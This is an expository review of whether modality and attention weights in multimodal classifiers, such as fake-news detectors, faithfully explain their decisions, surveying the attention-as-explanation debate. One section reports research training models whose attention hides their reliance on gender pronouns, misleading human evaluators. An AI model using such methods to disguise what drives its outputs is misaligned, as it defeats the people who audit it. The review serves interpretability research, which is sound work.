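# Modality Attention Weights as Explanations of Multimodal Classifiers, and Attempts to Ground Them in Cross-Modal Ambiguity

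## What are modality weights, and what would make them an explanation?

A multimodal classifier is a model that labels an item using two or more kinds of input, or modalities, such as text, images or audio. Uses include detecting fake news, recognising emotion in conversation and diagnosing disease. Many of these models multiply the features of each input by a learned number, called a modality weight (or, in some papers, a gate weight), before assigning a label. The weight is easy to read off and can differ from item to item, so people often take it for that input's share in the decision. This interpretation affects what people do, since a moderator who is told that a post was flagged because of its picture will check the picture.

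*Cross-modal Ambiguity Learning for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the CAFE detector, gives the example of a fake post whose text describes an accidental cremation and whose picture shows a smiling person. The story is lurid enough to raise doubts by itself, and the photograph, though otherwise unremarkable, clashes with it. A classifier could give this post the same label, "fake", because of the text, because of the clash between text and picture, or because of an irrelevant quirk of the image file.

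### From post to verdict

*Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector called FND-CLIP. Given the cremation post, it first uses networks called encoders to turn the story and the photograph into vectors, which are lists of numbers. BERT, a language model, encodes the story, and ResNet, an image network, encodes the photograph. CLIP, a model trained on image–text pairs to place matching pairs close together, encodes both. FND-CLIP joins the BERT and CLIP vectors for the story end to end to form the text feature, and the ResNet and CLIP vectors for the photograph to form the image feature. These two features are unimodal, meaning that each comes from one modality alone. It also joins the two CLIP vectors to form a cross-modal feature, which depends on both modalities. Small networks then shrink each of the three features to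 64 numbers.

One more adjustment precedes the modality weights. FND-CLIP measures how similar the two CLIP vectors are, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the cross-modal feature by it. If the smiling face is a poor match for the story, the cross-modal feature shrinks at this point. The model then combines the text, image and cross-modal features $m_t$, $m_i$ and $m_c$ as a weighted sum,

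$$m = a_t m_t + a_i m_i + a_c m_c,$$

and a two-layer network turns $m$ into a verdict of real or fake. The three numbers $a_t$, $a_i$ and $a_c$ are the modality weights.

The module that produces them is small enough to describe completely. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from the squeeze-and-excitation network, which Hu, Shen and Sun (2018) designed to reweight the channels inside an image network. The "squeeze" reduces each 64-number feature to a single number, in FND-CLIP the feature's average plus its maximum. For the "excitation", the three resulting numbers, $s$, pass through two layers of three units each, and a sigmoid function presses each output into the range from 0 to 1:

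$$a = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 s)\big).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are 3×3 tables of learned numbers, and GELU is a standard smooth non-linear function. The formula omits the constant terms such layers usually add. The module's only input is three pooled values per post, so two posts with the same values receive the same weights, even if their words and pictures differ. FND-CLIP's training objective rewards only correct labels and does not specify what a weight of 0.4 should mean.

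Zhou and colleagues report the weights for several posts. A fake post about a 400-kilogram turtle gets 0.415 for text, 0.118 for image and 0.467 for the cross-modal feature. A fake post about a knife attack gets 0.392, 0.211 and 0.397, and a real one about refugees at a Budapest railway station gets 0.406, 0.159 and 0.435. The text weight barely changes, and the real post falls between the two fake ones on all three weights. A modality weight also doesn't show whether that modality pushed the verdict toward "real" or "fake". These are only a few chosen examples, but they do little to explain why one post was judged fake and another real.

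The module was meant to improve accuracy, but the evidence that it did is modest. Without it, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.7% on Weibo, a Chinese dataset, and from 88.0% to 87.3% on Gossipcop, a dataset of celebrity news. On the political dataset Politifact, it stayed at 94.2%. Zhou and colleagues chose the training epoch with the best test accuracy, which makes differences of one percentage point or less hard to trust.

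Other classifiers compute or apply the weights differently. COOLANT, the fake-news detector in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-modal Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023), squeezes by averaging alone and joins the weighted features end to end instead of adding them. *RAEGNet* (2026), another fake-news detector, skips the squeeze. Its gate takes the full text and image features as input and ends in a softmax, which forces the weights to sum to 1, so more weight for the text always means less for the image, and the numbers look like percentages. Sigmoid weights have no such constraint. (The scores that Zhou and colleagues print do sum to 1, so they may have rescaled them for display.) The humour and sarcasm classifier in Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat's *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) applies the weights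 later still, to the class scores from a separate classifier for each modality. Some models learn a vector of gates, one for each position in the feature, and their developers average the gates afterwards to get one number per modality.

### Other kinds of attention in the same model

Papers often call the weighting module an "attention mechanism", which can be confusing because a single model, such as COOLANT, can contain three different mechanisms of that name. COOLANT's text encoder is BERT, which uses token-level attention to set how much each word or word fragment draws on every other. In the cremation story, it might tie "cremated" to the name of the victim. Researchers have long disputed whether such token weights explain a text model's output. COOLANT then computes association weights between its text and image representations and uses them to build the cross-modal feature. This step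 is a type of cross-attention, which usually links words to image regions, for instance "cremated" to the smiling mouth. The weighting module is the third mechanism, and it assigns the three modality weights after the other two steps.

Token attention and cross-attention distribute emphasis among small pieces of the input. A modality weight multiplies a whole feature, so it cannot be used to single out a word or a corner of the photograph. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommender systems, also distinguishes which modality matters more from which features within one modality were decisive.

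### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation of a classifier's decision is an account of what led the model to its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for the distinction between two separate qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how closely it matches the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality are not evidence of its faithfulness, because people do not know what the model did. They also warn against accepting that a model is interpretable by design before anyone has tested the claim.

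Suppose a classifier labels the cremation post fake, with weights of 0.25 on the text, 0.10 on the image and 0.65 on the cross-modal feature. Most people would find this explanation plausible, because they would also have pointed to the clash between the gruesome story and the cheerful face. But the classifier may have based its verdict on the word "cremated" alone, which could have reached it through the cross-modal feature because that feature contains an encoding of the text. The explanation would then be unfaithful. Now suppose the image had a weight of 0.80 and the verdict really did depend on compression marks in the file. The weights would look odd to a moderator but would still be a fair guide to how the classifier reached its verdict.

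*Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023), a broader review of the field, sorts explanations by aim. Introspective explanations concern a model's internal logic, while justifications present its predictions in a form that people find easier to follow. Modality weights look introspective because the model computes and uses them. This is much of their appeal, but it does not make them faithful, since a weight can accurately describe one multiplication inside the network and still explain the decision poorly. The review lists identifying the modality with the highest impact on a prediction among the challenges the field still has to address.

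### Scaling, contribution and reliability

Much of the disagreement over modality weights arises because people use one number to answer several questions. The narrowest question is how the model scaled a feature, which the weight gives by definition. If $a_i$ is 0.1, the model multiplied the image feature by 0.1. But the weight may not be the only multiplier. FND-CLIP multiplies the cross-modal feature by a similarity score before applying the weight, so the overall factor is smaller than a weight of 0.467 suggests.

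A modality's contribution, by contrast, is how much it changed the output. For the image in the cremation post, this means asking whether the classifier would still have called the post fake with another photograph, or with none. Answering that requires an intervention on the input, or a calculation that stands in for one. Contribution also concerns the photograph itself, whereas the weight $a_i$ applies to the image feature. Replacing the smiling face with a hearse would change the image feature, the cross-modal feature, the similarity score and, through the pooled values, all three weights.

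A modality's reliability, meaning how far it can be trusted as evidence about the true label, is separate from its influence on the classifier. A doctored photograph is unreliable evidence about the event it supposedly shows, but it may still sway a classifier completely. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion* (2026) makes this point about an earlier emotion classifier with a softmax gate over text, audio and video. In that classifier, a modality can get a large weight because its activations, the numbers flowing through that part of the network, happen to be large, even when its signal is noisy or corrupted. The paper's remedy is to score each modality separately for every emotion, because a voice may be informative about anger but not about another emotion.

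Researchers do not always distinguish a modality's reliability from its contribution to the output. Liang and colleagues describe the output of one weighting module as a "reliability score" for each modality and, in the next sentence, as weights that "directly measure how much each modality contributes" to the recommendation. Both descriptions could be true of a particular model, but reliability has to be checked against the truth, and contribution by comparing results when the inputs are altered.

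Wang and colleagues raised another objection in 2023, that a squeeze-and-excitation module "cannot explain why such weights are assigned to each modality". They therefore trained the weights toward targets based on an ambiguity score, which measures how far a post's text and image diverge. That addresses where a weight comes from, but a reader could know exactly why the photograph in the cremation post received 0.1 and still not know whether the photograph affected the verdict.

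### The strong reading in 2026

The strong reading, that a modality weight measures the modality's contribution, is also in current use well outside fake-news research. In *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction*, Bai, Tsion and colleagues (2026) estimate energy scores for homes in Westminster, London, from tables of building attributes, assessors' written notes and spatial data. Their model is mainly a regression model, with a classifier attached to help training. They extract the softmax weights "for modality contribution analysis and interpretability", and conclude from them that the model relies mostly on text, then on spatial data, and that "the tabular modality contributes the least". Their own ablation, in which they trained a separate model for each combination of inputs, gives a different order. The best pair was tables plus text, so leaving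 out the spatial data did less harm than leaving out the tables. Both results can be right, because a retrained model shows which information is useful but little about what the original model used. But a council officer who read only the weights would misjudge which records are worth collecting.

*Radiomics--Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification* (2026) describes a kidney-cancer classifier that combines radiomics (predefined measurements from a scan) with features from a pretrained image model. The classifier's gate is a vector of 512 numbers per patient, where low values favour radiomics. The mean gate value was about 0.12 on the internal test set and 0.13 on 41 outside cases, and the paper infers that the model "primarily relied on structured radiomics descriptors". The similar means show that the gate behaves consistently across the two groups. But the claim that the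 model relied on radiomics is the strong reading of the gate, and the gate values alone cannot support it.

In fake-news detection, *F2IND-IT!* (2026) describes its module, which has one attention score per modality, as one that "adaptively balances each modality's contribution". Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *IMEX-FND*, writing that their weight vector "doubles as an attribution". They support this claim better than most, because their training method gives the weights a meaning that a plain gate lacks. The weights apply to five small expert networks, and during training the researchers replace one stream of features at a time with noise, so that the expert for text-only information learns to react when the text stream is missing and to stay steady otherwise. But each expert still reads all the streams together, so the weight on the "text" expert doesn't measure the contribution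 of the text alone. The weighted result also enters the final feature with a coefficient of only 0.3, while the other 0.7 goes to a plain sum of the streams, which the five weights don't affect.

*Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) tries to justify reading the weights as an explanation through the model's structure. The model has a separate prediction branch for each modality and each pair of modalities, plus one that uses all of them, which makes seven branches for three modalities. Contribution scores are derived from how the model mixes the branches' predictions. The pair branches at least allow joint evidence from two modalities to be scored separately from the evidence in each one.

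*PQFA* (2026), which studies a text-and-image classifier, warns that the model's gate values are not "direct causal attributions of raw text and image importance". Cross-attention mixes the two modalities before the gate acts, so each of the gate's inputs contains information from both. The gate tends to favour the image side, and the paper cautions that even if removing the text reduced accuracy more than removing the image, this would not mean the gate ought to favour the text.

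## What did the dispute over attention in text models establish?

Researchers had already argued about whether attention weights on single words explain a text model's predictions. By 2019, many text classifiers ended in an attention layer, which gives each token (a word or word fragment) a non-negative weight, makes the weights sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. Researchers often displayed the weights as heatmaps and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, and the dispute that followed produced experiments that apply to almost any learned weight.

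### Correlation and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction faithfully, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving it to different words should change the prediction. Their main models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so the vector for each word also carries information about the words around it.

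They compared attention with two measures. The gradient is how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how far the output moves. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's τ,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of words, $C$ counts the pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Across datasets and classes, attention's average τ with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and with leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. So much of the trouble seemed to lie in the encoder, which mixes words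 together before attention weighs them.

For the other condition, they changed only the trained model's attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. Random shuffling moved that output by a median of 0.006. The clearest exception was a task of spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and shuffling the attention on positive cases did change the prediction.

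Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention should not be treated as an explanation. They conceded that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either, that the many irrelevant words in a text may lower τ, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

### Erasing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test. They ignored everything before the attention layer and asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering it by importance. They set a vector's weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and ran the final classification step again. The tasks were sorting questions by topic and predicting review ratings, with five or ten classes.

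Some results favoured attention. Erasing the highest-weighted item nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random item, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties in weight. But the predicted class rarely changed. In recurrent models that usually weigh ten or fewer sentences, erasing the top sentence changed it in only about 9% to 14% of test cases, depending on the dataset. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. A low rate of changed decisions is therefore weak evidence against attention weights as explanations.

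A comparison of rankings is less open to that objection, because redundancy affects every ranking. Serrano and Smith counted how many items they had to erase, from the top of a ranking down, before the decision changed. They ranked the items first by attention and then by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of the test texts. In every such model, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder.

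### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns its attention parameters together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation does not refute the first. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, and a two-class model reduces each review to a single number. Many sets of weights can therefore produce the same number.

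This second objection depends on what an explanation is for. Other possible explanations don't matter if attention only has to offer a plausible one. But if the explanation has to be faithful, it is a problem when the weights can change freely without affecting the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this, but objected that nobody had yet shown it happening in a properly trained model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest retrains the model with all attention weights forced to be equal. When the task was to distinguish world news from business news, the F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They set aside both of their news datasets, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

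They also trained the same model from eight random starting points, or seeds, to see how much the attention weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the weights were quite stable. On the negative diabetes cases, they varied widely between seeds, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

Another test moved the trained attention weights into a simpler network, which looks at each word without its neighbours. If the weights are arbitrary, they should be of no help to it. The last test trained an adversary: a complete second model that copies the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. For each text its loss was

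$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their attention weights $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$, which measures how one probability distribution differs from another. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards differences in attention. The table gives F1 scores for the full model and for the simpler network under different weights.

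| Dataset | Full model, learned attention | Full model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, its own learned weights | Simple network, full model's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
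| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The full model's weights helped the simpler network on all four datasets, and helped it more than weights it learned itself. The network did much worse with the adversary's weights, except on anemia. Still, on every dataset Wiegreffe and Pinter could train an adversary that matched the original model's F1 score with clearly different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search.

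The simple-network test shows that attention tends to pick out words that are informative about the label. That is closer to reliability than to contribution, because a word can be useful to any classifier without being what this classifier relied on. The adversaries matter more for judging whether attention faithfully shows what the classifier relied on, and they support a weaker form of Jain and Wallace's original claim.

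### Hiding a word from the weights

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could train a model to use certain words while its attention weights suggested otherwise. They added a penalty to the training loss,

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big),$$

where $I$ is the set of words to hide and $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word $i$. The penalty grows as attention on those words grows.

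In one task the model had to label biographies as male or female, and the pronouns alone determined the correct label. An ordinary BERT model put 80.8% of its attention on the pronouns, averaged over its attention heads (parallel sets of weights), and got every label right. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, that share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%. A BERT model trained without the pronouns reached only 72.8%, so the penalised model must have been using them. On a sentiment task, however, the strongest penalty lowered a BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT lost almost none.

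Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students biographies in which the highlighting represented a model's attention weights. The models predicted whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician, and they relied partly on gender. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced none, though they rated the highlighting nearly as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). The sample was very small, but the students' answers were almost unanimous.

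The models used the pronouns in different ways while giving them little attention. The BiLSTM copied information about the pronouns into the vectors of neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero in the trained model, it still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model, which could not pass information between words, made the pronouns' vectors longer, so the pronouns still affected the output despite their tiny weights. Setting those weights to zero cut its accuracy to about 50%. Erasure at the attention layer therefore detects the enlarged vectors but not the copying, which can be detected only by removing the words from the input.

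The experiment shows that a low weight does not prove that a model ignored something, and that an extra loss on the weights can change them a great deal while the model keeps using the same information. Because these models were trained to mislead, the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

### Highlighted words that push the other way

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. In a bad restaurant review that also mentions good service, both the praise and the complaint may be bright. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test takes the item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, removes or masks it, and computes the change in the model's confidence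 in its original prediction $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

For attention, a violation occurs when $\Delta C$ is negative, meaning the model's confidence rose when its most highlighted item was removed. For methods that also give negative weights, a violation occurs whenever the weight and $\Delta C$ differ in sign.

Raw attention failed on 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about photographs in the VQA 2.0 dataset. An item with no consistent direction of influence would fail about half the time. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, cut the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. The models in the photograph tasks included VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers (networks built mainly from layers of attention) that process text and images together. Liu and colleagues also found that common faithfulness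 scores barely differed between explanations that passed the test and ones that failed.

The test counts only the sign of the change, so a negligible rise in confidence counts as a violation just as a large one does. Its results are also compatible with reading attention purely as strength of influence, for or against an answer. But readers usually take a highlighted region as a reason for the answer, and in the questions about photographs that reading was wrong four times in ten.

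### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Jain and Wallace's correlation test assumes that gradients and leave-one-out are a fair standard. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether newer attribution methods, which score each word's importance to a prediction, agree with each other. They compared attention with five of these methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the text with a neutral baseline. The other two methods approximate SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs.

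On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, attention's average τ with these methods was between 0.05 and 0.27, which fails Jain and Wallace's standard. But the two versions of SHAP, which are meant to estimate the same quantity, correlated with each other at only 0.04 to 0.18. Only methods built on one another reached moderate agreement. If the candidate standards disagree this much, attention's correlation with any one of them cannot show whether attention is right or wrong.

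Neely and colleagues give two further reasons. First, rankings can differ even when the explanations look alike. In one sentiment example, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01 because the methods ordered the unimportant words differently. Second, there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together make a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank first.

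The criticism has less force for the older models. On the two sentiment datasets with a BiLSTM, attention was the outlier. It agreed with the five other methods at only 0.11 to 0.25, while LIME agreed with the remaining four at 0.44 to 0.65, although it works quite differently from them. Instead of correlating methods, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several and having people judge which explanation fits their intuition, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

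### Transformers and the mathematics

Much of the early evidence came from recurrent networks. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a small transformer mathematically, with one layer of attention followed by a linear classifier. With a single attention head its output is

$$f(x) = W \sum_t \alpha_t v_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention on token $t$, $v_t$ is the vector that the layer passes on for it, and $W$ is the classifier's row of learned numbers. For a long text in which no word repeats, they proved that the importance LIME gives to the word at position $t$ is approximately

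$$\tfrac{3}{2}\, W\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}\big).$$

The terms marked $h$ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts where the word was. Attention therefore appears in the explanation only multiplied by $Wv_t$, which a heatmap leaves out. If $Wv_t$ is zero, the token contributes nothing to the output however much attention it receives, and if $Wv_t$ is negative, more attention lowers the output further. The gradient also contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate to some extent. The proof does not cover deeper networks, where later layers transform the result again.

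Lopardo and colleagues review other mathematical studies from 2023 and 2024. Wen and colleagues found that a transformer could stay accurate on a language of nested brackets even when the attention pattern in a single layer was almost random. Li and colleagues found that a transformer with uniform attention could still learn topics nearly as well as possible, because other parts of the network compensated. These settings are simple and artificial, but the results show that the useful information need not be in the attention weights.

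*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 whether it failed or succeeded. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, which does not directly indicate what information the model uses. The comparison is observational, and averages over many heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

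### From words to modalities

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, reports a finding by Vashishth and colleagues that attention over a single text works like a gate and does not explain the model's reasoning. In tasks that relate two texts, such as translation, changing the weights substantially hurt performance, and attention was a better indicator of importance. The single-text finding is relevant to modality weights because a modality weighting module is also designed as a gate, though it scales two or three large features instead of hundreds of words.

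Jain and Wallace's correlation test doesn't work for a single post because there are too few weights. With two weights, Kendall's τ can only be 1 or −1. With three, it can only be 1, ⅓, −⅓ or −1, and two random rankings match perfectly one time in six. Researchers can still compare across posts, for instance by checking whether the image weight is higher where changing the image has more effect on the verdict.

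Erasure can be applied directly to modality weights. In a detector such as FND-CLIP, a researcher can set the image weight to zero and see whether the verdict changes. If a softmax produced the weights, the remaining ones should be rescaled, as Serrano and Smith did, but sigmoid weights need no rescaling because they have no fixed sum. The researcher also has to replace the photograph itself, because information from it would still reach the classifier through the cross-modal feature, much as information about the pronouns passed through neighbouring words in Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM. The violation test, in which the researcher removes the feature with the largest weight and checks whether confidence in the verdict rises, needs no changes.

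Alternative weights are easier to interpret here than in text. Take a classifier with a softmax gate over text and image and a linear final layer. Its score is

$$s = a z_t + (1 - a) z_i,$$

where $a$ is the text weight, and $z_t$ and $z_i$ are the scores that the text and image features would give alone. Changing $a$ leaves $s$ the same only if $z_t = z_i$. In that case both features push equally hard in the same direction, and a text weight of 0.9 does not mean that the text decided the matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about 179 adjustable weights has no force against a test with one. It regains some when there are three independent weights, or when the final layers are non-linear, as in FND-CLIP.

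Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights and random-seed tests require only retraining the model. Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation on FND-CLIP that is similar to the equal-weights test. Removing the weighting module made no difference on Politifact, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's criterion, that dataset is poorly suited to treating the weights as explanations.

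## Why can a modality's weight differ from its effect on the decision?

Much of the answer follows from the arithmetic of fusion. Suppose a classifier multiplies a text feature $h_t$ and an image feature $h_i$ by their weights, adds the results, and applies a linear final layer with coefficients $u$. Leaving out the constant term, its score is

$$s = u\cdot(a_t h_t) + u\cdot(a_i h_i) = a_t z_t + a_i z_i,$$

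where $z_t = u\cdot h_t$ and $z_i = u\cdot h_i$ are the feature effects, meaning what each feature would add to the score if its weight were 1. A higher score counts toward "fake". Some models, such as COOLANT, join the weighted features end to end. With a linear final layer, each feature would then have its own block of coefficients, but the score would still have this form.

### A weight has no fixed scale

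If a developer halves $a_i$ and doubles every number in $h_i$, the score stays the same, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the image adds. Suppose the text of the cremation post has a weight of 0.8 and a feature effect of 0.5, so it adds 0.4 to the score. If the photograph has a weight of only 0.2 but a feature effect of 5, it adds 1.0, more than twice as much as the text.

Forcing the weights to sum to 1 doesn't solve this problem. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, with feature effects of 0.8 and 2, would produce the same two contributions. The first version of the model would seem to rely on the text and this one to treat the inputs equally, but both would give the same verdicts and have the same training loss if the loss depends only on those verdicts.

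The factors that a weight leaves out do vary in trained networks. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured one of them, vector length, in BERT's token attention, where each output is a sum of token vectors multiplied by their weights. The separator token, which marks the boundary between passages, often received a large weight but had a short vector, so it added little to the output. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this token and only −0.06 for most others. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors but not lower weights, so a heatmap of the weights would not show that these words contributed less.

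In current models that process images and text together, a large attention weight can also have little effect on the output, though this depends on the model. *Attention sinks* are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image in most of the models it examined for them. The sinks' combined contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the full output vector, and removing it barely changed the output's direction. But in some layers of Gemma-4, the sinks had vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the direction a great deal.

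In multimodal classifiers, the imbalance can also lie in the coefficients $u$, where the modality weights don't show it. *MMCosine* (2023) found that in audio-visual classifiers the coefficients for audio, the easier modality, grew much faster during training than those for the visual input. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) explains why this growth reinforces itself. The dominant modality has larger gradients, so its coefficients grow faster and soon reduce the training error to almost nothing, which leaves the weaker modality little error to learn from.

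*MMCosine* corrects the imbalance by normalising the features and coefficients, so that the class scores depend on the angles between them and not on their lengths. That removes the rescaling trick, but features of equal length can still affect the score differently, because a feature at right angles to $u$ adds nothing to it, whatever the feature's length or weight.

Averaging a vector of gates loses even more information. *PQFA* has a separate gate for each position in its fused feature, and the gate values range widely, while the averages for whole items fall in a narrow band. Suppose the text gates at two positions are 0.9 and 0.1. Their average of 0.5 suggests an even balance, but if the final layer ignores the second position, the only position that affects the decision weights the text nine times as heavily as the image.

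### Evidence against the verdict

The weight is positive, but the feature effect it multiplies can be negative. Suppose a post's photograph looks genuine, and the image has a weight of 0.6 and a feature effect of −1, while the text has a weight of 0.4 and a feature effect of 3. The contributions are −0.6 and 1.2, which add up to 0.6, so the classifier labels the post fake. The image has the larger weight but counts against that label. Percentages also stop making sense here, because the text supplies 200% of the score and the image −100%.

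This happens in pathology, where classifiers divide a tissue slide into patches and give each patch an attention weight. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, point out that harmless tissue resembling cancer may get a high weight because it is useful evidence that cancer is absent. *No negatives needed* (2025) found slides with an "inverted attention heatmap", on which normal tissue had higher weights than the tumour, even though the same model's patch scores located the tumour correctly. On other slides the weights and scores agreed, so a doctor could not have told from the attention map alone whether it was inverted.

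With more than two labels, each label has its own coefficients, so a photograph with a single attention weight might count toward "satire" and against "fabricated" in the same post.

The missing sign is only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues also ran their violation test with the attention weights multiplied by only the gradient's sign or only its size. On questions about photographs, the sign alone reduced failures from 40% to 27% and the size alone reduced them to 25%, while the full gradient reduced them to 6%. Size probably helps because it moves items with little effect out of first place.

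### The weight on a cross-modal feature

In FND-CLIP's turtle post, the cross-modal feature had the largest weight, 0.467. Nothing in the model justifies crediting half of that weight to the text and half to the image. If the feature were simply a text part plus an image part, a linear final layer would let a researcher separate their contributions. But FND-CLIP multiplies the whole feature by the similarity between the text and the image, so a different photograph changes that similarity and therefore how much the text part adds.

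The general difficulty is that when a model multiplies the contributions of two modalities, the product cannot be divided into a share for each. If the text supplies 2 and the image supplies 3, setting either to zero removes all 6.

### Changing the image changes the text's weight

In FND-CLIP a new photograph also changes the weight on the text, and the same can happen in the simpler two-feature model. Suppose that replacing the photograph changes the weights to $a_t'$ and $a_i'$ and the image's feature effect to $z_i'$. The score then changes by

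$$\Delta s = (a_i' z_i' - a_i z_i) + (a_t' - a_t)\,z_t.$$

The last term is an effect of the image that works entirely through the text, and it can change the classifier's decision. Suppose the classifier calls a post fake when the score exceeds 0.3, the text's feature effect is 0.5, and neither of two photographs has any feature effect. With the first photograph, the text weight is 0.8, so the score is 0.4 and the classifier calls the post fake. With the second, the text weight is 0.4, so the score is 0.2 and the classifier calls the post real. The image's own contribution is zero in both cases.

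The gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derived for their small transformer has a corresponding term, which depends on how far a token's vector differs from the weighted average of all the vectors. For a softmax gate over text and image, a slight increase in the image's input to the softmax changes the score at the rate

$$a_t a_i (z_i - z_t).$$

In the cremation example, the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.72. The indirect effect is small only if one weight is close to zero or the two feature effects are nearly equal.

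Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, avoided the problem by holding the weights fixed. Their model predicts heart failure from a patient's past visits. For a diagnosis code $k$ recorded at visit $j$, they calculate the contribution

$$\omega = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot e_k)\, x_{j,k},$$

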